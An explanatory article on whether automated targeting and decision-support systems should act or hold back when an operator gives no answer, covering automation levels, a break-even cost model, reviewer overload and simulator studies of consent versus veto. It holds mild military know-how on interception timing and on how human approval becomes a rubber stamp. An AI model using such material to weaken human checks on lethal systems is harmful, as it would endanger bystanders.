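# Acting or Withholding by Default in AI Decision-Support and Targeting Systems

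## What is the difference between acting by default and withholding by default?

Automated systems that recommend or carry out consequential actions usually leave some role to a person. For example, software may propose shooting down an aircraft or changing a ship's course, and an operator can accept or refuse. The operator may also fail to respond because time is short, the communications link has failed or they are distracted. The system's default is what its designers have decided it will do in that case. A system with a *default to act* carries out its proposed action unless a person stops it, while a system with a *default to withhold* takes no action unless a person approves it. Much of the debate over this choice concerns weapons, particularly air and missile defence, but the same choice arises in cars, ships and other civil machinery.

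Suppose that a warship's defence system has classified a low, fast-approaching object as an anti-ship missile. The console displays a proposal to fire an interceptor, and the officer on watch has twenty seconds to respond. If she presses "approve", the interceptor launches, and if she presses "reject", it does not. The default affects the outcome only if the twenty seconds pass and she has pressed neither button. In that case, a system that acts by default launches the interceptor, while one that withholds by default does not.

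The silence test classifies a system by what it does in the *no-answer case*, when the responsible person neither approves nor rejects before time runs out. In the withholding design, the officer's consent is an *approval gate*, meaning the process cannot continue without it. In the acting design, she has a *veto window*, a limited time to stop something that will otherwise happen. With a gate, the incoming missile sets the twenty-second deadline, and a late approval may still be useful if the missile has not yet arrived. With a veto window, the twenty seconds end when the interceptor launches, and a late veto is useless unless the interceptor can abort in flight.

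Silence also has more than one cause. The officer may have studied the track and decided to let the proposal stand, or she may have fainted. The system receives no input in either case.

### Levels 5 and 6

Engineers have had terms for these two designs for decades. The terms come from a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), and from the ten-level scale of automation that grew out of it. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only when its program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

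*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) places the two designs next to each other in the middle of its scale of automation. At level 5, which withholds by default, the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, which acts by default, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call level 5 *management by consent* and level 6 *management by exception*.

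The scale ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has, so the move from level 5 to level 6 looks like one small step among nine. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the person's causal role changes in kind at this step, because at level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time.

One can check the claim by removing the person at each level. At levels 4 and 5, the computer suggests an action but does not carry it out. At level 6 and above, the action goes ahead. The result of the silence test therefore changes only once on the scale, between levels 5 and 6. The other levels still mark useful differences, such as whether the computer offers one option or a full list, and Baum and Laux present their distinction as a complement to the scale.

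### In, on and out of the loop

The more familiar terms for these arrangements are human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, where the loop is the repeated cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. Baum and Laux find the spatial metaphor unhelpful and define the terms by the person's causal role. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and *on the loop* if the process normally produces its output unaided but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it.

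Acting and withholding by default differ over the whole run of cases. A person in the loop is necessary for every output, whereas a person on the loop is necessary only for the outputs they altered. Baum and Laux accept that the difference disappears in a single case where the person does something, since an officer who vetoes a launch has determined the outcome just as much as an officer who refuses to approve one.

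Baum and Laux's definitions also cover approval that has become a habit. Suppose an officer has approved four hundred proposals in a row without reading them. She is still in the loop, and still a gate, because the next proposal will wait until she approves it. But Baum and Laux do not call this oversight. They define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system, who is in a position to intervene, and who can thereby substantially reduce the risks. An officer who approves everything does not meet that definition. By contrast, an officer who watches a veto window attentively and lets a sound launch go ahead makes no causal difference to that launch, but her watching has value because she would have stopped a bad one.

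*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, adds a requirement to the definition of a human in the loop. No action occurs without this person's approval, and they must also have time to evaluate each recommendation. A human on the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the machine acts independently. With the human out of the loop, the machine observes and acts by itself, perhaps after some initial guidance, which may suit places where regular communication is impossible. Someone who approves out of habit is in the loop under Baum and Laux's causal definition, but arguably not under Hobbs and Li's if the pace leaves no time to evaluate anything. The causal definition seems better for asking about defaults because a system can wait for approval without anybody thinking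 while it waits, and this definition keeps those two facts separate.

Time also matters when a system acts by default. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot react fast enough to correct it, so the driver is not meaningfully on the loop at that moment. A half-second veto window on a warship would leave the crew in much the same position. People can still set limits beforehand, such as the distance at which the brakes engage, and Baum and Laux count this as a separate, anticipatory form of control. Naval commanders do something comparable when they set the state of their weapons by standing orders before any threat appears.

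Since labels vary between authors and between industries, they are a poor guide to which default a system has. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) collects several codes for autonomous ships, and the codes contradict one another:

- In the code of the UK Marine Industries Alliance, a "Directed" vessel acts only if an operator commands or permits it. A "Delegated" vessel declares what it is about to do and does it after a certain time unless the operator objects.
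- Bureau Veritas, a certification agency, also has a "delegated" degree, but there a human must confirm the decisions. One word covers opposite defaults.
- The American Bureau of Shipping puts the veto level under the heading "human in the loop", which is where most other writers put the approval level.

A buyer who read only the labels could order the wrong ship. The silence test gives the same answer under any of them.

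### Silence and doubt

The *default on doubt* is how an object is treated when the system or the crew is uncertain about it, for example because the radar return is ambiguous or an aircraft does not answer an identification signal. Somebody must have decided whether to treat such an object as hostile or as harmless until shown otherwise. This default is easy to confuse with the default on silence, which determines what happens when the officer does not respond. The two are independent, so all four combinations are possible, as these invented examples show.

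| | In doubt, treat the object as hostile | In doubt, treat the object as not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| On silence, withhold | An air-defence console marks any aircraft that fails to answer an identification signal as hostile and recommends firing, but nothing launches until an officer approves. | A targeting tool leaves unidentified vehicles off its list, and an attack on a listed vehicle still needs an officer's approval. |
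| On silence, act | A ship's gun fires on any fast incoming object that its software cannot identify, unless a sailor halts it. | A ship's gun fires, unless a sailor halts it, on objects that closely match a known missile, and holds fire on everything else. |

A system that withholds by default when its operator is silent is not necessarily safer for bystanders. Consider an airliner with a broken transponder, the device that answers identification signals. The console in the top left cell waits for approval, but it has already marked the airliner as hostile, so the passengers depend on an officer doubting the display. The gun in the bottom right cell needs no approval to fire, but it leaves the airliner alone unless its sensors mistake it for a missile. Someone who wants to know how a system treats them in the worst case therefore has to ask about both defaults.

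### A default belongs to a step

Most weapon systems are chains of steps, and one step can act by default while another withholds, so a single label may not fit the whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and they propose that one system can automate each to a different level.

A targeting chain might nominate targets automatically, require approval to fire, and then guide the missile without further consent. This chain acts by default at nomination, where the software adds a vehicle to the list whether or not anybody is looking, and withholds by default at firing, where nothing is launched without approval. After launch it acts by default again, since the missile keeps steering itself if nobody responds. The operator is on the loop for nomination if they can remove an entry from the list, in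 the loop for firing, and out of the loop during the flight unless the missile accepts an abort command.

As long as at least one approval gate remains before the harm, the chain stops if no one responds. Once a person has given the last approval, the remaining steps default to acting and continue unless someone intervenes. Adding a gate early in the chain therefore doesn't help a person who changes their mind after the last approval.

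Existing machines are mixed in this way. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish a weapon's trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility functions. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate by themselves, but a person does the targeting. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, by contrast, finds targets automatically with motion detectors, but its trigger, navigation and mobility are not autonomous. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks a new route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before the driver could respond.

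The default applies to a particular step, so when people say that a human approved, it matters which step they mean. Suppose a commander approves sending a weapon over a stretch of sea for six hours to find and attack ships of a given type. The launch requires human approval, but the individual attacks do not. An official could truthfully say that a human approved the use of force, and a critic could just as truthfully say that no human approved the sinking of a particular ship. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their categories depend on how one divides up the decision process, and in a dispute like this the two sides have divided it differently. When someone says that a human approves, it is therefore useful to ask what the human is approving.

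### When a recommendation works as a default

The distinction between steps helps separate two classes of technology that public debate often conflates. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses, ranks or recommends but leaves a person to act on the output. It may flag relevant intelligence, forecast enemy movements or nominate targets. Armies can use it throughout the planning and assessment of attacks, whereas an autonomous weapon is used only in the phase where the attack occurs.

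Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished systems that can physically connect data processing to the use of force from systems that need a human to make that connection, according to Woodcock's (2023) conference report, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. By the silence test, pure decision support always withholds, because a recommendation causes no harm unless someone acts on it.

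A single system can act by default in one mode and withhold by default in another. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator carries out the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from such cases that configuration, orders and rules of engagement can determine which class a system falls into. US policy instead classifies weapons largely by who selects the target.

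A recommendation can nevertheless work as a default. Strictly, a default determines what happens when nobody answers, but a recommendation influences which answer takes the least effort. If the screen displays one target with an "approve" button beside it, agreeing takes a click, while disagreeing takes time and perhaps an explanation to a superior. Blanchard and Bruun worry about the user who becomes a "passive approver", and Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned at the panel that Woodcock recorded against reducing the human to a "rubber stamp". The US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons made a similar point while defending automation. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, it said that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any. It also made the separate claim that automation can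 itself be a way to implement judgment.

Software that ranks potential targets also influences which ones the user looks at. If an object is far down the list, the user sees no proposal or button for it and probably never considers it. In practice, the system withholds by default, even though no officer chose that for the object. Designers have some influence over these effects. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies military human-machine teaming, suggested at the same panel that a system could present several courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each, instead of only the output with the highest probability. The system would still have a gate, but no single option would be the obvious one to click.

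### The two errors and automation bias

A system and its operator can make two kinds of error. A *false engagement* is an attack on something that should not have been attacked or, in civil systems, a wrongful action. A *missed engagement* is a failure to attack, or act against, something that warranted it. Both differ from classification errors. Software that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship has produced a false positive, which leads to a false engagement only if an attack follows. Blanchard and Bruun describe this path as direct in an autonomous weapon, where the attack follows unless something prevents it, and indirect in decision support, where a person must first believe the output and then act on it. When the operator gives no answer, the default determines which error is possible. If the officer on the warship stays silent, withholding produces a missed engagement if the object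 is a missile, and acting produces a false engagement if it is an airliner.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. It is separate from the no-answer case, and withholding by default protects against it less than one might expect. A biased officer approves the launch at an approval gate and lets the time run out in a veto window, so the interceptor launches under either design. If the software fails to detect a real missile, the console displays no proposal, and an officer who relies on it has nothing to approve or veto.

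## When does the choice of default change the outcome?

Suppose an officer would make the same decisions under both designs. She would let a launch run in a veto window if she would approve it at an approval gate, and veto it if she would refuse it at the gate. The default can then change the outcome only in cases she does not decide. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, make this assumption in their model of an autonomous weapon, where the two designs differ only in whether the operator's choice requires an active response.

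Silence in a veto window may be deliberate consent, so the no-answer case here includes only officers who had not decided when time ran out. An approval system with a "reject" button records these cases, because the proposal expires without anyone pressing a button. A veto system records consent and indecision as the same blank entry, so a navy could use one for years without learning how often its crews fail to decide.

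### The break-even point

Four quantities determine which default leads to the smaller loss. *N* is the share of all recommendations that nobody answers. *q* is the probability that the target in an unanswered case is valid, meaning that the system should act against it. *F* is the loss from a false engagement, and *M* is the loss from a missed one. Correct actions and correct restraint have zero loss.

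If the system acts by default, it attacks every target in the unanswered cases. A share 1 − q of them are invalid and cost F each, so the average cost per recommendation is N(1 − q)F. If it withholds by default, it attacks none of them. A share q were valid and cost M each, which comes to NqM. Subtracting gives the amount by which acting costs more than withholding:

N × [(1 − q)F − qM]

Acting is the better default when this is negative, so when qM is greater than (1 − q)F. Rearranged, that is

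q > F / (F + M)

In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 go unanswered, and q is 0.9, so 90 of the unanswered targets are valid and 10 are not. If a false engagement is twenty times as bad as a missed one (F = 20, M = 1), acting by default produces 10 false engagements, for a total harm of 200, while withholding produces 90 missed engagements, for a total harm of 90. Withholding does less harm because q is below the break-even value of 20/21, or about 0.95. If the two errors are equally bad (F = M = 1), the total harm is 10 from acting and still 90 from withholding. Acting then does less harm because q is well above the new break-even value of 0.5.

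The choice of default depends on how bad a false engagement is compared with a missed one, as well as on how often the software is right. If the software is right nine times in ten, acting by default would be justified as long as a false engagement is no more than nine times as bad as a missed one. Beyond that, withholding would be the better default. If a false engagement is 99 times as bad, more than 99% of the unanswered targets would have to be valid to justify acting by default.

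The gap between the defaults is proportional to N, even though N does not appear in the break-even condition. If the crew left only 10 cases unanswered instead of 100, with the same q, the gap at F = 20 would shrink from 110 to 11. An organisation whose members disagree about F and M can therefore reduce the effect of that disagreement by getting more cases answered.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used the same threshold decades ago in a setting with much lower stakes. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an incoming email and inferred the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of the four combinations of whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. The expected utilities of acting and not acting are straight lines when plotted against that probability, and the program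 should act when the probability is above the point where they cross. If F is the harm of an unwanted action and M is the loss from failing to take a wanted one, the lines cross at F/(F + M).

LookOut could also ask the user whether to act. In a university lecture on interaction design, Mutlu presents Horvitz's analysis as two thresholds that separate three regions: inaction, dialogue and autonomous action. In a weapon system, however, the console has usually asked already, and the default applies because no one answered. If time allows, a designer could have the system ask a second officer before it applies the default. When a user did not answer, LookOut withheld the service. Its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a wait that depended on the probability that the user wanted the service.

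Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a closely related expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a fault. It uses the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. They also discuss criteria other than expected value, which matter when one of the errors is catastrophic. For example, someone minimising the worst possible loss would ignore q, withholding if F exceeds M and acting if M exceeds F. With F = 2, M = 1 and q = 0.9, that person withholds, although acting has the lower expected loss.

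### Which cases go unanswered

The software's overall accuracy is the right value for q if people leave cases unanswered at random, but there are good reasons to think they often don't. An operator may hesitate over an ambiguous track, check a second display, and run out of time. A reviewer with a long queue may clear the obvious entries first and leave the puzzling ones to expire. In both situations the unanswered cases are harder than average, and if they are also harder for the software, a smaller share of its targets among them will be valid.

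The better default can change if the unanswered cases differ from the rest. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are valid and that a false engagement is four times as bad as a missed one, so the break-even value of q is 0.8. If the 100 unanswered cases resemble the rest, acting causes 40 units of harm and withholding causes 90, where one unit is the harm from a missed engagement. But if 30 of the 100 are invalid, q is 0.7, and acting causes 120 units while withholding causes 70, even though the software's overall accuracy is the same.

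Other causes of silence affect q differently. A broken communications link interrupts clear and unclear cases alike, which leaves q near the average. A salvo of missiles might overwhelm a crew with targets that are nearly all real, which could raise q above the average. Two systems with the same software and the same number of unanswered cases could therefore need opposite defaults because the operators of one hesitate while those of the other are overwhelmed by a real attack.

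An organisation can estimate q by reviewing expired proposals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends a method that would work here. Reviewers judge past cases with enough time and resources to establish the truth, and the organisation compares their judgments with what people caught under a normal workload. This is harder for a weapon than for office software, because nobody may ever learn what an unidentified track was. Still, a rough estimate from expired cases seems better than the accuracy figure from the software's acceptance test.

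### When people answer differently

The assumption of identical answers is convenient and probably false, since experiments have measured differences in how people behave under the two arrangements.

If 90 of the targets in the 900 answered cases are invalid, and approvers stop 60 of them while vetoers stop 45, the veto design allows 15 more false engagements. At F = 20, these add 300 to its total loss, whereas the two defaults differed by only 110 in the no-answer cases. For simplicity, this example assumes that neither group blocks any valid target.

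| Costs | Default | No-answer cases | False engagements in answered cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 20, M = 1 | Withhold | 90 | 30 × 20 = 600 | 690 |
| F = 20, M = 1 | Act | 200 | 45 × 20 = 900 | 1,100 |
| F = 1, M = 1 | Withhold | 90 | 30 × 1 = 30 | 120 |
| F = 1, M = 1 | Act | 10 | 45 × 1 = 45 | 55 |

When the two kinds of error are equally bad, acting by default still does less harm than withholding, despite the weaker vetoes. But the extra mistakes lower the ratio of F to M at which this stops being true. In the no-answer cases alone, acting causes 10F of harm and withholding causes 90M, so acting is better as long as F is less than nine times M. With the 15 extra false engagements included, acting causes 25F more harm from false engagements than withholding does, while avoiding 90M, so it is better only if F is less than 3.6 times M. When F is between 3.6 and 9 times M, an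 analyst who looked only at the no-answer cases would choose the wrong default.

The difference could also favor the veto design, because approvers may refuse or delay valid attacks that vetoers would have let through, at a cost of M each. If *a* is the number of additional invalid targets that get through under the veto design, and *b* the number of additional valid ones, then the veto design costs an extra aF − bM on top of the difference in the no-answer cases. In the table, a is 15 and b is 0. If b were 60, with F = M = 1, those additional valid attacks would reduce the cost of acting by default by 60.

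The largest numbers in the table are in the column for answered cases. Even under the better design, approvers let through 30 invalid targets, for a loss of 600, several times the loss from either default in the no-answer cases. Training, a second sensor or more time per decision could easily matter more than the default if it helped people catch those targets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests inserting known-bad outputs into the approval stream and counting how many the overseers catch. Those counts would replace the invented 60, and the same test with a veto window would replace the 45.

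### A time budget at sea

A person may fail to answer simply because there is no time. The clearest example is a missile that flies just above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The distance at which the radar can first see it is approximately

distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The constant allows for the usual slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, which lets a radar see somewhat beyond the geometric horizon.

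For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is about 28 km. At 900 metres per second, between two and three times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 31 seconds.

The officer has only part of those 31 seconds to decide. The radar must detect and track the object, the software must classify it, and an interceptor must have time to reach it at a safe distance from the ship. Suppose, again with invented figures, that detection and classification take 6 seconds, the launcher needs 2, and the interception must happen at least 5 km away. An interceptor as fast as the missile takes almost 6 seconds to fly 5 km, and it must get there while the missile is still almost 6 seconds from the ship. That leaves about 12 seconds for a human decision, compared with 20 in the earlier example of the officer at her console. Allowing time for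 a second shot, in case the first misses, would leave even less.

A taller mast gives the officer little extra time. Raising the antenna from 20 to 30 metres adds less than five seconds, because the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the antenna's height. A slower missile gives the officer much more time, about a minute at 300 metres per second after the same deductions. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres would have a horizon of about 235 km, which the fast missile would take more than four minutes to cover, but the radar may lack the power to detect so small an object at that range. Layers of humid air just above the sea can also lengthen or shorten the actual detection range. The horizon formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the time available, and late detection reduces that time.

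*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automating software security, gives a useful ratio for this problem, the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. When the ratio falls below one, a person cannot approve each action in time, so the remaining choice is to let the system act without approval or not to automate the action. In the cost model, N approaches 1 for that class of target. If officers need thirty seconds to judge a track, requiring their approval to fire at the fast missile would in effect be a decision not to defend the ship against it, because the interceptors would not launch in time.

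But the 12 seconds that a sea-skimming missile allows are not typical. A building that a targeting system has proposed as a command post will usually still be there tomorrow, so the missile's short deadline doesn't justify attacking the building before reviewers answer. If they leave the proposal unanswered, it is probably because they have too many other proposals to review.

### Thirty recommendations an hour

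Suppose software produces 30 recommendations an hour and a proper review takes five minutes. One reviewer can complete 12 an hour, which leaves 18, or 60%, unanswered. Two reviewers would leave 6. Three could answer them all, but would still fall behind whenever recommendations arrived in a burst.

If the recommendations never expire, the 18 unanswered cases each hour build into a backlog of 144 after an eight-hour shift. Clearing it would take the same reviewer twelve hours, and it grows again the next day. If the recommendations do expire, the default determines the outcome of 18 cases an hour. With q = 0.9, those cases would include on average 16.2 valid targets and 1.8 invalid ones. Withholding would miss the valid targets, while acting would produce more than forty false engagements in a day of continuous operation.

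A third way to deal with the excess is to review faster. At two minutes each, one person can answer all 30 cases, so N falls to zero and the default appears not to matter. But the reviewer now has less than half the time per case and will probably stop fewer invalid targets, so errors that would have occurred among unanswered cases occur among answered ones instead. A low rate of unanswered cases is a good sign only if reviewers still spend as much time on each case.

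*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations prevent this by setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. They should track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each case. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers. The recommendation comes from civil use, and it suits the planned attack on a building much better than it suits a ship under attack, which cannot slow its decisions.

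Hiring may not keep up with the growth in AI output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns the review of AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, argues that extra staff raise capacity linearly at best, while the load on supervisors can grow at a compound rate. It proposes capping the load at what an institution can handle, but describes the cap as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it gives commanders no number to adopt. Even without that hypothesis, simple arithmetic shows how a backlog can form. If three reviewers can just manage 30 recommendations an hour and the software doubles its output to 60, they will leave 30 unanswered each hour.

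### What the cost model leaves out

F and M are the weakest part of the calculation because people have good reason to dispute them. A missed missile harms a ship's crew, while a false engagement harms an airliner's passengers. Someone who puts F at four times M needs q above 0.8 before acting by default, and someone who puts it at fifty times M needs about 0.98. At q = 0.9, the first would act by default and the second would withhold. Douer and Meyer point out that the values of a system's designers may differ from those of its operators. This matters because the designer usually chooses the default and the operator supplies the answers. F also varies from case to case, since a false engagement might waste an interceptor on empty sea or kill friendly troops. An average F is adequate for the arithmetic, but it could hide a class of targets that needs a different default.

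The model also treats each error as a separate event. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists the combinations of error for a weapon in which either the operator or the machine can prohibit an attack. Such a weapon attacks a protected object only if both mistake it for a legitimate target, but it misses a legitimate target if either one mistakes it for a protected object. Suppose each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the weapon attacks 1 protected object in 100 and misses 19 legitimate targets in 100. If they always err together, the second check adds no protection, and the weapon attacks 10 protected objects in 100 and misses 10 legitimate targets in 100.

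Douer and Meyer assume that the human's information and the machine's are uncorrelated, which they consider plausible when, for example, one relies on optical signatures and the other on electromagnetic ones. An officer who sees only the symbol the software draws on the screen has no independent information. Errors can also coincide between systems. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data, which makes that model a single point of failure. If a whole fleet used the same model, ten false engagements might occur on the same night instead of over ten years.

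An adversary can change q and N deliberately. Feldman and colleagues note that attackers who learn the weaknesses of a classifier, software that sorts objects into categories, can flood it with false alarms while making real threats harder to detect. If an enemy adds 30 decoys an hour to the reviewer's 30 recommendations, of which 27 are valid, she still completes 12 reviews, so 48 cases go unanswered instead of 18. If she picks cases at random, only 45% of the unanswered ones are valid, and with F = M = 1 the better default switches from acting to withholding. But withholding now misses 21.6 valid targets an hour instead of 16.2. The enemy gains under both defaults, because the system wastes or misdirects attacks if it acts, and the reviewer is overloaded if it waits. An enemy who knows the default can choose which weakness to exploit, so a q that analysts measured in peacetime may be badly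 wrong once a war begins.

Escalation is harder to put into the formula, because the first false engagement in a crisis may do far more harm than the twentieth in a war. Suppose each false engagement had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war a million times as bad as a missed engagement. That would add 1,000 to F and raise the break-even value of q from about 0.95 to 0.999. Nobody knows the real probability, and small changes in the guess affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Restraint doesn't always reduce the danger, either. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an opposing automated system might classify the shutdown of an active one as a weakness to exploit, which would make it risky to change the setting during a confrontation.

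Finally, the formula assumes that the outcome is final if no one responds, but a late approval may still work, whereas a late veto usually cannot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". Withholding has value because it keeps the decision open for as long as the deadline permits, but the model sets that value at zero.

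With F = M = 1 and q = 0.9, acting on an unanswered case has an expected loss of 0.1, and withholding for good has an expected loss of 0.9. Suppose instead that the system waits a few seconds and asks again, that the officer then always answers correctly, and that the delay makes the defence too late in 5% of cases. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, less than half that of acting at once. Waiting remains the better choice until the chance of being too late reaches about one in nine. That chance would pass one in nine within seconds for the fast missile, but may never reach it for a building that will still be standing next week.

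## How well do people approve, and how well do they veto?

The worked model used invented figures for how many bad proposals get past people who approve and people who veto. Researchers have tried to measure the difference in simulators for more than twenty years, usually by having one person supervise several unmanned aircraft. Their results conflict. Operators did better with management by consent in one experiment, did better with management by exception in another, and showed no measurable difference in a third.

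The automation in these older experiments followed fixed rules or made errors at a rate the experimenters chose. None of it had learned from data. The results are therefore evidence about how people respond to a proposal or a countdown, but they can't show how people would cope with the kinds of error current AI makes.

### Consent ahead, then exception ahead

The best-known result in favour of consent comes from Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002). One operator supervised up to four simulated aircraft in a search for targets, working manually, by consent or by exception. According to the summary in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

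Three years later a group at MIT got a different result, reported in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). The group gave each of twelve people (students, cadets and serving military personnel) four simulated aircraft and a list of air-defence targets to destroy at set times. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

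The participants worked in four groups of three. In three groups, the operator had to arm and fire each weapon by hand, with help that ranged from a plain table of times to a timeline with suggested schedule changes. In the fourth group, the computer armed and fired by itself once an aircraft reached its assigned target in the right time window. A box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand let the operator veto the action.

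Under the silence test, the system withheld by default in the first three groups and acted by default in the fourth. But the computer never proposed a shot and waited for consent, so no group had an approval gate for weapons. The experiment therefore compared vetoing with firing by hand.

The veto group did best on several measures. Its aircraft spent the least time waiting for the operator's attention. In the busier session it also scored significantly higher than the group with suggested schedule changes (chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference), but not significantly higher than the other two groups. Part of this advantage follows from the design. If an operator forgets a target, the computer in the veto group destroys it on schedule, whereas an aircraft that has to be fired by hand circles until the time window closes.

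The experimenters also cancelled some targets during the sessions and announced this in a text message with an audible alert. A strike on a cancelled target was the experiment's equivalent of a false engagement. The twelve participants made eight of these strikes, seven in the busier session. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell note that the veto group made more of them than the two groups with timelines. They read this as a sign of automation bias, with operators content to let the computer fire without checking the updated list.

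The evidence for that reading is weak. The differences between the groups had a p-value of 0.878, so if the level of automation had no effect, chance would produce differences at least that large almost nine times in ten. With three people in each group, one careless participant could account for the whole pattern.

The group that fired by hand from a plain table also struck more cancelled targets than the timeline groups. Automation bias is a poor explanation, since no computer was firing for them. Mitchell and colleagues report that the table group and the veto group were also slower than the other two to answer questions during the sessions, so both may have had less attention to spare for incoming messages.

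### Five seconds to avoid a collision

Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, studied a task with a much shorter deadline. Airliners carry a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and the pilot has five seconds to respond. At NASA's Ames Research Center, six licensed pilots received these instructions while flying a simulated unmanned aircraft through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. Each pilot flew four 45-minute missions with different controls.

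In the manual condition, the pilot clicked on the next point of the route, typed a new altitude and confirmed it. A second set of controls, called "knobs", was meant to make this quicker. In the exception condition, the pilot saw a proposed altitude change and could click "accept" or "reject". If the pilot did neither within five seconds, the aircraft changed altitude by itself. In the last condition, the aircraft followed every instruction automatically.

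Pilots took 3.5 seconds on average to respond under exception, 10.8 seconds by hand and 12.2 seconds with the knobs. They complied with 90% of the instructions under exception, 74% by hand and 64% with the knobs. When pilots did not comply, some had judged that no collision would occur, some turned instead of climbing or descending, and some typed the wrong altitude.

These figures favour exception, but the default may explain little of the difference. The experiment had no consent condition, in which the same box would have expired without moving the aircraft, so the pilots under exception differed from the others in two ways. Their system acted on silence, and they had a button that replaced several steps of editing. The comparison of response times is also biased towards exception, because the box closed after five seconds, which kept slower answers out of the average.

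The response rates give a rough idea of the default's share of the improvement. The pilots answered about 96% of the instructions under exception. If the other 4% were all timeouts, and Kenny and Fern counted each of them as compliance, the pilots' own choices would still account for compliance of about 86%, well above the 74% they achieved by hand. On that assumption, most of the improvement came from the single click.

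The time limit is still a reason to act by default on this task. Kenny and Fern note that a satellite link can add up to two seconds of delay. The full delay would raise the average from 3.5 to 5.5 seconds, which is over the limit even for pilots who have only one button to press.

### A direct comparison with no difference

The cleanest comparison of consent with exception is Reynolds's (2009) master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management*. The participants were 24 students, split equally among trainee pilots, trainee air traffic controllers and human factors students. Each student flew one simulated mission by consent and one by exception, in random order. The aircraft followed its route automatically and sent back 15 images of vehicles on the ground. Software drew a red box around each vehicle it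 classified as a threat, and it was right 80% of the time. The student had to check and correct the boxes while watching for intruding aircraft and a warning light.

In the consent condition, an image stayed pending until the student accepted or rejected it. In the otherwise identical exception condition, the computer processed the image by itself after 15 seconds, unless the student had dealt with it or pressed a "hold" button that restarted the countdown.

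| Measure | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Images handled correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Average time per image | 3.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Self-rated workload (higher is harder) | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.19 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. *Situation awareness* is how well a person perceives and understands what is happening and can anticipate what comes next. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues later published the comparison as a journal article, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (2013), so the thesis and the article count as one result.

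Although the experiment had few participants, its comparison of accuracy is fairly precise because each student worked under both arrangements. The variances that Reynolds reports imply a 95% confidence interval that extends about two percentage points on either side of zero, so a large difference in accuracy on this task is unlikely.

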